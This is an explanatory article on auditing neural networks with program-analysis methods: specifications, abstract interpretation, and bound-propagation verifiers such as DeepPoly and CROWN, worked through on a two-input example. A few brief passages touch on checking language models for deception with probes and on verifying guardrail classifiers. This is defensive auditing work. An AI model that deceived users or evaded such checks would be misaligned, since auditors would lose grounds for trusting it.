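# Auditing neural networks with methods from program analysis

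## Neural networks as programs to be analysed

Program analysis is the branch of computer science that establishes facts about software without running it on every possible input. Its tools can show that a flight-control program never divides by zero, or find an input that makes it do so. Since about 2017, researchers have adapted these tools to trained neural networks, the numerical models used in image recognition and language modelling. This was a natural step because a trained network is itself a program, though nobody wrote it line by line.

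Alan Turing did early work on both program analysis and neural networks. In 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number, by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas. In 1948 he had proposed "unorganized machines", a very simple form of neural network. The two lines of research had almost no contact until recently.

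Auditing is one reason to apply program analysis to neural networks. An auditor examines a model and must justify a claim about it to others, such as a regulator or a customer. Testing supports a claim about the inputs tested, so an auditor who runs ten thousand images through a classifier without finding an error still cannot rule out an error on the next one. Program analysis can support a claim about a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one, but it may require a lot of computation, and the claim is often narrow.

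### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the output a score for every label the image could receive. The network computes the output using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps until the network does well on examples. After training they are fixed, like the constants in any other program.

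The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a popular activation function defined as max(0, y). It leaves a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero ("off"). Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A network with ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

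A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1. Its two neurons compute y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 - x2, and its output is f = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2). As a program it reads:

```
y1 = x1 + x2
y2 = x1 - x2
if y1 > 0: a1 = y1
else:      a1 = 0
if y2 > 0: a2 = y2
else:      a2 = 0
f = a1 + a2
```

*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates larger networks in the same way, with a loop for each neuron's weighted sum and an if-statement for its ReLU. In the smaller example, the inputs x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 give y1 = 1 and y2 = -1, so the program takes the first branch of the first if-statement and the second branch of the second, and returns 1. An input's activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off, and it corresponds to a path through the program. Someone might want to prove that f is at most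 2.5 for every permitted input. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this, since there are infinitely many of them.

### Static analysis and Rice's theorem

Static analysis examines a program's text to answer questions about what the program can do. According to *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), compilers have relied on it since the early 1960s, for instance to remove code that no execution can reach. Later tools look for errors such as pointers that lead nowhere, array accesses outside the array's bounds, and secrets that reach public outputs. They give the programmer a list of warnings tied to lines of code. Some can also guarantee that errors of a given kind never happen.

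No such tool can be perfect. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack. Møller and Schwartzbach show why with a one-line program that sets x to 17, runs some other program T, and then sets x to 18. If an analyser could always decide whether a variable keeps the same value, it could also decide whether T halts, because x stays at 17 exactly when T never halts. Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this for every T. Møller and Schwartzbach also prove that no analyser can decide whether a program may fail, even if the analyser only has to handle programs that halt on all inputs.

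A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property. By Rice's theorem, no verifier for general programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish all at once. Many commercial analysers give up soundness by skipping awkward language features. A verifier that may answer "don't know" gives up completeness. One that runs the program above and waits for x to change gives up guaranteed termination, because it never answers if T never halts.

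Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always answers "don't know" is sound. The engineering effort goes into giving a definite answer often enough to be useful. The word "sound" also needs care in an audit because, as Møller and Schwartzbach point out, people who build testing tools call a tool sound when every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others. This is nearly the opposite of the guarantee a verifier offers.

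### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave static analysis a general theory that most sound analysers now use. The analyser tracks sets of values through the program instead of single values, and describes each set by a simple shape. The simplest shape is an interval. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 11. The family of shapes is called the abstract domain, and the rule that computes how an operation changes a shape is called the transfer function.

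The condition for soundness is short. Let F be an operation of the program, z a shape, γ(z) the set of values that z stands for, and F# the transfer function for F. Then F# is sound if

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)) for every shape z.

The new shape must contain every value that the operation can produce from the old set. If each step meets this condition, so does the whole program. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) applies the same definition to program statements and neural network operators, so the theory carries over unchanged, although the abstract domains for networks are mostly new. For loops, the analyser analyses the loop body repeatedly until the shapes stop growing, and it often enlarges them on purpose so that this happens sooner.

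Interval arithmetic can cause false alarms. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and a program computes d = x - x + 1 and then 1/d. The true value of d is always 1, but interval arithmetic does not track that both occurrences of x have the same value, so it places x - x between -10 and 10 and d between -9 and 11. Because that interval contains zero, the analyser warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

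With enough work on precision, the method has succeeded on industrial code. Astrée, which researchers in Paris began to build in 2001, checks C programs for run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 the tool proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. The program has 132,000 lines, and the proof took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC.

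Such a result can take considerable tuning. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes the analysis of a control program of about 200,000 lines, at roughly six hours a run. The first run raised 467 alarms. Changes to how the analyser handled loops reduced the number to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from a single interpolation function, which divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. That difference is never zero, but the analyser had merged all positions in the table into one range, so it could not rule out division by zero. When the engineers told it to treat each position separately, the number fell to 11, and they eventually removed every false alarm.

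Astrée's developers had already given it abstract domains made for this family of programs, including one for digital filters. The tool does not accept programs that use recursion or allocate memory as they run. Its result is also limited to freedom from run-time errors, and Souyris and Delmas write that this is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe".

### Symbolic execution

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) proposed a method halfway between testing and proof. The method runs a program on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs, so the program's variables hold formulas. For example, a program that adds three numbers, run on the symbols a, b and c, returns a + b + c, and this one run covers every possible test.

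When the run reaches an if-statement, the values seen so far may allow both outcomes. The execution then forks, and each copy records the assumption it has made. The accumulated assumptions are called the path condition, and they describe exactly the inputs that follow that path. Any solution of the path condition is a concrete test input, so if a path leads to a bug, the method can produce an input that triggers it.

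For most programs, the tree of paths is infinite. King's example is a program that raises X to the power Y by repeated multiplication. If Y is a symbol, execution forks at every iteration of the loop, because Y could always be larger. In practice, symbolic execution usually explores only some of the paths and produces tests. It can prove a property only if it explores every path. A later variant, concolic testing, runs the program on an ordinary input, records the path condition, and then solves for an input that takes a different path.

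### Automated program repair

Automated program repair starts from a known fault, usually shown by at least one failing test in a program's test suite. A repair tool first looks for suspicious statements, which are those that the failing tests execute and the passing tests mostly do not. It then tries changes to those statements, such as replacing "less than or equal" with "less than" or adding a check for a missing value, and reruns the tests on each candidate. Other tools use symbolic execution to work out what a faulty expression should have returned, then search for an expression that returns it.

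The result is a patch for a programmer to review. Review matters because tests cover only a sample of behaviour, and a patch can pass all of them by deleting the feature that failed.

### What changes when the program is a network

In one respect, networks are easier to analyse than ordinary software. Any loops in a feed-forward network, where data moves only from input to output, run a fixed number of times. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, loops once per element of the input, so Albarghouthi can treat it as a loop-free network of known length. Networks also have no pointers, and Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a network translated into a program has no side effects.

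A program without loops can still be hard to analyse. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a program that reads three integers and checks whether their cubes add up to 42. It has no loops, yet whether any input passes the check was an open question from 1954 until 2019, and answering it took more than a million hours of computing. A ReLU network is more tractable because it multiplies its inputs only by constants. Once the activation pattern is fixed, the remaining computation is linear, and maximising a linear function over a region with flat sides is a routine problem.

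For the two-input network there are four patterns to check:

| y1 | y2 | f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 - x2 | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So f never exceeds 2, and the property "f is at most 2.5" is true. The same procedure would work for any feed-forward ReLU network, so a verifier for such networks can be sound, complete and certain to finish. But it may take too long, because each extra ReLU can double the number of patterns, and thirty ReLUs allow about a billion. Cleverer methods skip most of the patterns, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

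A network with thirty ReLUs is a toy example. Gopinath and colleagues wrote in 2018 that networks with thousands of neurons were well beyond the symbolic tools of the day, and Singh and colleagues wrote that newer verifiers, which are generally incomplete, can handle millions. Language models evaluate even more activation functions because they repeat their computation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with 100 layers and 50,000 activation functions in each would evaluate five billion of them on a text of 1,000 tokens.

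Arithmetic also matters more in a network than in ordinary software. Much of the meaning of ordinary software is in its control flow, where one branch handles a valid request and the other an error. In a network, both branches of every if-statement lead to the same next sum, and the network's behaviour depends on the exact values of its weights. An analyser that slightly overestimates the range of possible values at each neuron passes the excess on to the next layer, where it can grow. Singh and colleagues conclude that the classical abstract domains, which work well for ordinary programs, are a poor fit for networks, which have many nonlinear steps and few loops.

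A network also has no lines that correspond to something a person intended. When Astrée raised an alarm, it gave the file, line and columns, so an engineer could read the code there and work back to the cause. A wrong label on an image can't be traced to one place like this, because thousands of weights contribute to it and nobody chose any of them for a reason they could state. This makes repair harder, and it also affects proofs. Singh and colleagues warn that, because neurons lack the meaning that a program's variables have, a verifier may prove a network safe based on features that make no sense to a human reader.

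Finally, Astrée's users did not have to invent the property they proved. The C language standard determines what counts as a run-time error, and it is the same for every program. Networks have no comparable standard. The program for the two-input network cannot divide by zero or read outside an array, but an auditor would learn nothing useful from a proof of this. The property that matters is usually that the network does its task correctly. Nobody can write down what that means for recognising a cat or translating a sentence, which is why people train networks for such tasks. An auditor can write down partial requirements, for instance that a slight change in brightness must not change the label. Choosing these requirements takes knowledge of the domain, and some researchers, including Albarghouthi, consider it harder than the verification itself.

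## Writing down the property to be checked

A verifier accepts a requirement only as a specification, which has two parts: a set of inputs, and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form as

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)),

where f is the network, P describes the inputs and Q describes the acceptable outputs. For the two-input network, P is "x1 and x2 both lie between -1 and 1" and Q is "f is at most 2.5".

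To check this, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q. Here that would be a pair of values in the box for which f is greater than 2.5. No such pair exists, since f never exceeds 2, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property. If the limit were 1.5, the search would find x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where f is 2.

Specification files therefore describe a violation of the property rather than the property itself. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) set out this convention for the yearly contest between verifiers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It is easy to get wrong. If someone writes the desired property, "f is at most 2.5", in the file, the verifier will return a harmless input such as (0, 0) as a "counterexample". If the network's output is always above 2.5, the verifier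 will return "unsatisfiable", which looks like a proof of the property even though the property fails for every input.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

VNN-COMP uses two file formats. An ONNX file holds the network, with its operations and weights, and a VNN-LIB file holds the specification. Because the two are separate, a verifier can work on the same network file that a company deploys. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, after a line with the version number, the example reads:

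```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

X[0] and X[1] stand for x1 and x2, and Y[0] stands for the output. The verifier looks for an input that makes all three assertions true.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that verifiers came to use incompatible variants. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output. People worked around these limits by changing the network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, an aircraft-taxiing controller, the permitted output depended on the input, so the designers added a connection that copied the inputs to the output. The designers of a power-grid benchmark built sines and cosines into the network because VNN-LIB had none.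 A proof then applies to the altered network, and an auditor has to check separately that this network matches the deployed one.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A specification can now refer to several networks, several inputs and outputs, and the activations of hidden layers. The arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the power-grid workaround remains necessary. The new version also makes the number type explicit. The word "real" in the example lets the verifier treat the network as exact arithmetic, although computers round every step, and Roy and colleagues warn that such a result may be unsound for the network as it runs. Writing "float32" instead makes the property apply to the rounded computation. VNN-COMP's tutorial in January 2026 covered both versions, so an auditor may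 encounter either.

Few people write these files by hand for a large dataset. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* describes a tool that compiles one high-level property into many queries, sends them to a verifier, and uses the answers to determine whether the original property holds.

### Properties that have a formula

Some of the best-known specifications concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. Of the ten properties, four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The original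 checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. These specifications are unusually clear because each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can describe a situation as a range of distances, speeds and angles.

An image has no such inputs, and the usual specification for an image classifier is local robustness. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

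d(x*, x) ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x*),

where x* is a chosen image, d measures distance and ε is the largest change considered. VNN-COMP's traffic-sign benchmark takes three networks, three photographs for each, and five values of ε from 1 to 15, which gives 45 specifications. All of them together cover only the surroundings of a few photographs. As *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out, each covers a tiny region made up of the reference image plus noise. A photograph of the same sign from another angle falls outside it.

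Other properties compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity means that a larger input must never give a smaller output. VNN-COMP checks this for networks that help a database estimate how many results a query will return. The two-input network is monotone in x1 but not in x2, since f is 1 at (0, -1) and 0 at (0, 0). The counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the specification needs two copies of the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a keyword that marks the copies as identical, so the verifier can reuse results from one copy for the other. Properties that relate several runs are called hypersafety properties. Urban applies this term to networks in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*.

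Fairness between matched individuals has the same structure. If two applicants differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex, the network must treat them alike. Urban's tool Libra certifies this for classifiers of tabular data, and where certification fails, it measures how much of the input space is affected. A network that never receives the applicant's sex satisfies this formula automatically, even if it discriminates through occupation or postcode. The formula also covers every combination of features, including applicants who could not exist, and Xie and colleagues note that this often makes counterexamples to such global properties of little value.

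A controller has to behave well over many steps, but a verifier usually analyses only one. Engineers handle this with a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number, rather like energy, that is lowest at the target. If every step lowers V, the system settles at the target, so the specification only has to cover a single step: for every state x in a region, V(next state) < V(x). VNN-COMP has a benchmark of this kind for a simulated quadrotor drone, with each specification covering a ring of states where c1 < V(x) < c2. A small ReLU network models the drone's physics, so a proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the network is accurate.

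Researchers have also verified properties more complex than simple inequalities on the outputs. For example, in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) verified that a learned model of a physical system respects conservation of energy.

### Text as the hard case

Slightly changing an image's pixels produces another image. But a language model first converts a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and most lists close to that embedding do not correspond to any sentence.

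VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark specifies properties for text classifiers, following the method in *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). It uses two collections of sentences: questions asking whether a chatbot is a robot, and medical queries. For each sentence, software generates paraphrases by introducing typing errors, changing words, or using the language model Vicuna to rephrase the sentence. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turns the paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space. The input set is the smallest box containing those points, and the output condition is that a classifier labels every point in the box "positive", meaning a robot question or a medical query. The benchmark contains 1,080 such specifications and allows 20 seconds to check each one. The proof covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not the much larger Sentence-BERT.

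The box contains points that no sentence maps to. A verifier may therefore reject a classifier because of an input that nobody could type, and the auditor can't tell whether this has happened because the embedding can't be reversed to turn the counterexample into text. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning. Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about identity. Two people reviewed a sample of Vicuna's rewrites from the robot collection and judged that 20% and 24% of them, respectively, had the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues found that at most 3 of 3,400 verified boxes contained a known sentence from the other class. The problem may therefore be small, although they could only check for sentences they had.

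The opposite problem is that the box misses paraphrases nobody generated. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating 144,500 new paraphrases of robot questions and 11,209 of medical queries, and counting how many fell inside the boxes. They compared boxes around paraphrases with plain cubes around each original sentence:

| Input sets | Robot: proved | Robot: paraphrases inside | Medical: proved | Medical: paraphrases inside |
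|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around paraphrases | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes give the most proofs but contain almost nothing a user would write. Boxes around paraphrases do better than cubes of similar volume, particularly for medical queries. Training the classifier on the boxes and using a stronger verifier raised the share proved to 88.41% for medical queries, but the best result for robot questions was 45.87%. The coverage figures are probably optimistic, because the test paraphrases came from the same kinds of machine edit as the boxes. The figures do not measure how many questions from real users would fall inside the boxes.

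*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies the same approach to guardrail classifiers, which screen messages to language models. It draws boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of harmful prompts.

### Properties without a formula

Many properties that auditors care about have no formula. Xie and colleagues give the example of a car that must brake at a stop sign. Written as a condition on pixels, this rule would have to cover every possible stop sign in every position and light. "The model does not deceive its users" is even harder to write down, because deception depends both on what the model represents as true and on what the user comes to believe, which is not in the network.

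Xie and colleagues propose using a second network as part of the specification. They would train a network g to detect stop signs and then require that

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is an ordinary formula over two networks, and their prototype verified such properties for small classifiers of traffic signs and handwritten digits. But the proof depends on g. If g misses a faded sign, the specification places no requirement on that image, so the car can drive on without violating the specification. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. For deception, g would have to be a language model that judges conversations, and a verifier would have to reason about two very large networks together. An auditor can instead run the judge on sampled conversations,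 but this is testing rather than proof, and the judge's errors add to the uncertainty.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, for example to detect whether a language model represents a statement as false. VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to hidden activations, so a specification can require the probe's score to stay below 0.5 for every input in a given set. A proof would show only that the score stays low. Experiments are needed to determine whether a low score means honesty, and the answer may change for inputs unlike those used to train the probe. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) instead uses activations to define the set of inputs, replacing the box around an image with an activation pattern typical of its class. These patterns matched 84% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, whereas verified regions around individual images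 were too small to cover test images. But the patterns come from the network under audit, so if it has learned to confuse two things, the specification may confuse them too.

A finite list of cases is much simpler. People can read each case and agree on the right answer, and the auditor only has to run the model. However, the result doesn't cover inputs outside the list. For a property like honesty, such a list is still the best starting point, because people can inspect how the cases relate to the property. A judge or a probe can extend the list if the auditor measures that tool's errors against human labels and reports them with the result.

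Sometimes a narrower property is enough. Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a verified classifier in front of a chatbot to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. When the classifier catches such a question, the system sends a fixed reply instead of the language model's answer, so the honesty of that reply doesn't depend on the language model.

### Signs of a bad specification

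A specification is vacuous if no input satisfies its conditions. If a typo changed the condition in the example to "x1 is at least 1 and at most -1", the verifier would find no counterexample and report a proof for any network. The same happens with a stop-sign specification if g never outputs "yes" within the input set. To catch this, an auditor can delete the output condition and run the query again. The verifier should then find an input unless the specification is vacuous.

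A specification can also cover too small a region to be useful. Proofs succeeded 97.86% of the time for the cubes of radius 0.005 around medical queries, but those cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 new paraphrases. An auditor should check how many new inputs, preferably from real use, fall inside the verified sets.

Finally, a useless model may satisfy the specification. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust and treats matched individuals alike. If its answer is always "positive", it also passes all 1,080 safeNLP specifications. Casadio and colleagues checked only the positive class because missing a dangerous question is worse than flagging a harmless one, but training for such specifications can push a classifier towards flagging everything. One of their networks caught 99.80% of the robot questions in a test set, but only 60.18% of the sentences it flagged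 were robot questions. On evenly divided data, a classifier that flagged every sentence would score 100% and 50%. For local robustness, certified accuracy guards against this problem because it counts a test input only if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves it robust. For other properties, an auditor can test the specification on a network with a constant output. If that network passes, the specification needs a further condition, or at least an accuracy figure reported with it.

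## Bounding all outputs with abstract interpretation

To prove that f never exceeds 2.5, a verifier only needs a set that contains every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs and no number above 2.5. To find such a set, abstract interpretation encloses the permitted inputs in a simple shape, applies a sound transfer function at each layer, and compares the final shape with the output condition. If part of the final shape breaks the condition, the result is "don't know", because the shape may contain outputs that the network never produces.

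*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) applied this method to image classifiers, using an analyser that let the user choose the abstract domain. The choice matters most at the ReLUs. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the shape is easy to handle exactly. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is *unstable*. Most domains cannot represent the corner in its graph, so the analyser substitutes a *relaxation*, a looser but simpler set of constraints that contains the true behaviour.

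### Intervals

The interval domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a layer y = Wx + b, the transfer function is

l_y = W⁺l_x + W⁻u_x + b
u_y = W⁺u_x + W⁻l_x + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. To make a sum as small as possible, the formula takes the smallest value of each input with a positive weight and the largest value of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

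In the two-input network, x1 and x2 lie in [-1, 1], so y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 - x2 lie in [-2, 2]. After the ReLUs, both lie in [0, 2], so their sum f lies in [0, 4]. The true maximum of f is 2, so this bound is sound but too loose to prove that f is at most 2.5. It is loose because y1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), while y2 reaches 2 only at (1, -1). Intervals don't record which input produced which value, so the analysis adds two maxima that never occur together.

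The method is very cheap, costing only a small multiple of an ordinary run of the network.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of some of these dependencies. It writes each value as

c + g1·ε1 + g2·ε2 + ... + gn·εn,

where c is a centre, the g's are fixed coefficients, and each ε is a "noise symbol" that can take any value from -1 to 1. Neurons share the symbols, so if ε1 appears in two of them, both move together when ε1 changes. The range of a single value is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients.

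This form represents weighted sums exactly. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats an example from AI2 in which a layer receives the values 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 and 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3, and computes twice the first minus the second. The constants and part of the ε1 term cancel, leaving 0.5ε1 + ε2 - 0.5ε3, which lies between -2 and 2. Intervals would give a wider range, from -3 to 3.

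At an unstable ReLU, AI2 cut the zonotope in two where the input is zero, set the negative part to zero, and enclosed both pieces in a new zonotope. DeepZ, a system that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced soon afterwards, has a transfer function made for the ReLU. The standard rule of this kind replaces ReLU(y) with

λy + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u - l) and μ = -l·u/(2(u - l)).

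This describes a sloping band that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. The new noise symbol covers the width of the band, so the description grows by one symbol for each unstable ReLU.

For the two-input network, x1 and x2 can serve as the first two noise symbols. Both ReLUs have l = -2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

ReLU(y1) becomes 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5ε3, ReLU(y2) becomes 0.5(x1 - x2) + 0.5 + 0.5ε4, and f becomes x1 + 1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4.

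The terms in x2 cancel, leaving f between -1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4, but the lower bound is looser than the interval bound of 0. This is because the lower edge of the band, 0.5y, is negative whenever y is, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. Neither domain is always tighter, but an analyser that runs both can conclude that f lies in [0, 3].

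### Linear bounds traced back to the input

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly, which gives each neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, as well as an ordinary interval. For an unstable ReLU with input y, the bounds are

λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y - l)/(u - l), where λ is 0 or 1.

The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 if u is at most -l and to 1 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the bounds.

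To bound a later neuron, the analyser substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with that neuron's upper bound, and each with a negative coefficient with its lower bound. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

The running example in the DeepPoly paper begins with the same two neurons as the two-input network. Since l = -2 and u = 2, each ReLU(y) is at most 0.5y + 1, and so

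f ≤ 0.5·y1 + 1 + 0.5·y2 + 1
= 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 - x2) + 2
= x1 + 2
≤ 3.

Here λ is 0, so both ReLUs are at least 0, and so is f. DeepPoly therefore places f in [0, 3]. This is tighter than the interval bound because the analyser substitutes numbers only after x2 has cancelled.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) presented a closely related method, CROWN. It too chooses linear bounds separately for each neuron, and it ends with one linear function of the input below each output and one above. For an upper bound A·x + b over a box of radius ε around an input x*, the largest value is

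A·x* + b + ε(|A1| + ... + |An|).

In the example, the upper bound is x1 + 2, the centre is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so the formula gives 2 + 1 = 3. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to adjust each neuron's λ between 0 and 1. This often tightens bounds considerably, but it can't lower the 3, because the calculation above uses only the ReLUs' upper bounds, which do not contain λ.

Both methods also cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, whose graphs are S-shaped. For such a function g on [l, u], DeepPoly uses two slopes: λ, the slope of the line joining the ends of the graph, and λ', the smaller of the slopes of g at l and u. The lower bound is a line through the left end of the graph, with slope λ if l is positive and λ' otherwise. When l is positive, the graph bends downwards, so it lies above the line joining its ends. The upper bound is a line through the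 right end, with slope λ if u is negative and λ' otherwise.

DeepPoly allows only one lower bound per neuron, although 0 and y are both valid lower bounds for ReLU(y). If it kept both, substituting them into a sum of p ReLUs would produce 2^p combinations. The restriction keeps the work for one neuron proportional to n²L, where n is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers.

Classification properties compare two outputs, and bounding their difference directly can be more precise than bounding each output separately. Singh and colleagues extend the small network with another layer and two output scores, for which DeepPoly computes the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These overlap, so they do not show which score is larger. When the analyser instead adds a neuron for the first score minus the second and traces it back to the input, it gets the range [1, 4]. The first score is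 therefore always larger, and the classifier's label cannot change.

### Why the error grows with depth

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates how interval error grows with the same pair of sums. If the next layer adds y1 and y2, the result is 2·x1, which lies in [-2, 2], but intervals give [-4, 4]. Applying the pair of sums twice doubles each input, so after ten such layers with no ReLUs the true range is [-32, 32]. Intervals double at every layer and reach [-1,024, 1,024]. Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact here because the calculation is linear.

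Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the calculation between two graphics processors, which forced them to use intervals instead of CROWN for some of the inner neurons. They compared the resulting bounds with those from full CROWN on three trained digit classifiers, each with 256 neurons per layer. The two-layer network didn't need the substitution, and its bounds agreed to within a millionth. The lower bounds on the outputs differed by up to 5.64 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. All the bounds were still sound, but a verifier could prove very little with an error of 792.

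Linear bounds also deteriorate with depth, because of the ReLUs. At an unstable ReLU, the upper line lies above the true graph by up to

-l·u/(u - l),

which is 1 for the range [-2, 2] and 2 for [-4, 4]. A wider range at one layer therefore means a looser relaxation, which widens the ranges at the next layer. Wider ranges also make more ReLUs unstable.

This is why small input sets are much easier to analyze. If x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between -0.1 and 0.1, then y1 and y2 are always positive, so neither ReLU needs a relaxation. Linear bounds then give the exact range of f, 0.8 to 1.2, while intervals still give the wider range 0.6 to 1.4.

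### The limit of treating each ReLU separately

DeepPoly drops one of the two lower bounds to save time, so a slower method could get tighter bounds by keeping both. The constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ y and a ≤ u(y - l)/(u - l) form a triangle around the graph of a = ReLU(y). No smaller convex shape contains the graph, so this is the tightest convex relaxation that relates a ReLU's output only to its own input y. A linear-programming solver can maximise f subject to all the neurons' triangle constraints at once.

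On the two-input network, the upper bound is still 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both y1 and y2 equal 1, so the true ReLU outputs are 1, but each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. The triangle for y1 covers the range from -2 to 2. When x1 = 1, y1 is never negative, so the ReLU returns y1 unchanged. The triangle cannot use this fact because it is defined in terms of y1 alone.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in practice in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations all fit one framework, then computed the best result possible within it for ReLU networks. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and used classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, some trained normally and some trained to resist attack. They compared what they could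 prove with the results of projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the network's gradients to search for a counterexample. A network's true robustness lies between what a verifier can prove and what an attack fails to break. Solving the relaxation exactly did not significantly narrow this gap, so an auditor who gets "don't know" from CROWN is unlikely to gain much by spending days on an exact solution of the same relaxation.

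One way past the barrier still handles one neuron at a time, but relates the ReLU's output to all the inputs of its weighted sum instead of to the sum y. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed this approach. In the two-input network it allows the bounds

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2
ReLU(x1 - x2) ≤ 1 - x2,

which hold because x1 is at most 1 and x2 lies between -1 and 1. Adding them gives f ≤ 2, the exact maximum. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many bounds of this kind, so the method searches for the useful ones as it needs them. In tests on standard verification problems, its fast version proved more than any method confined to the triangles could.

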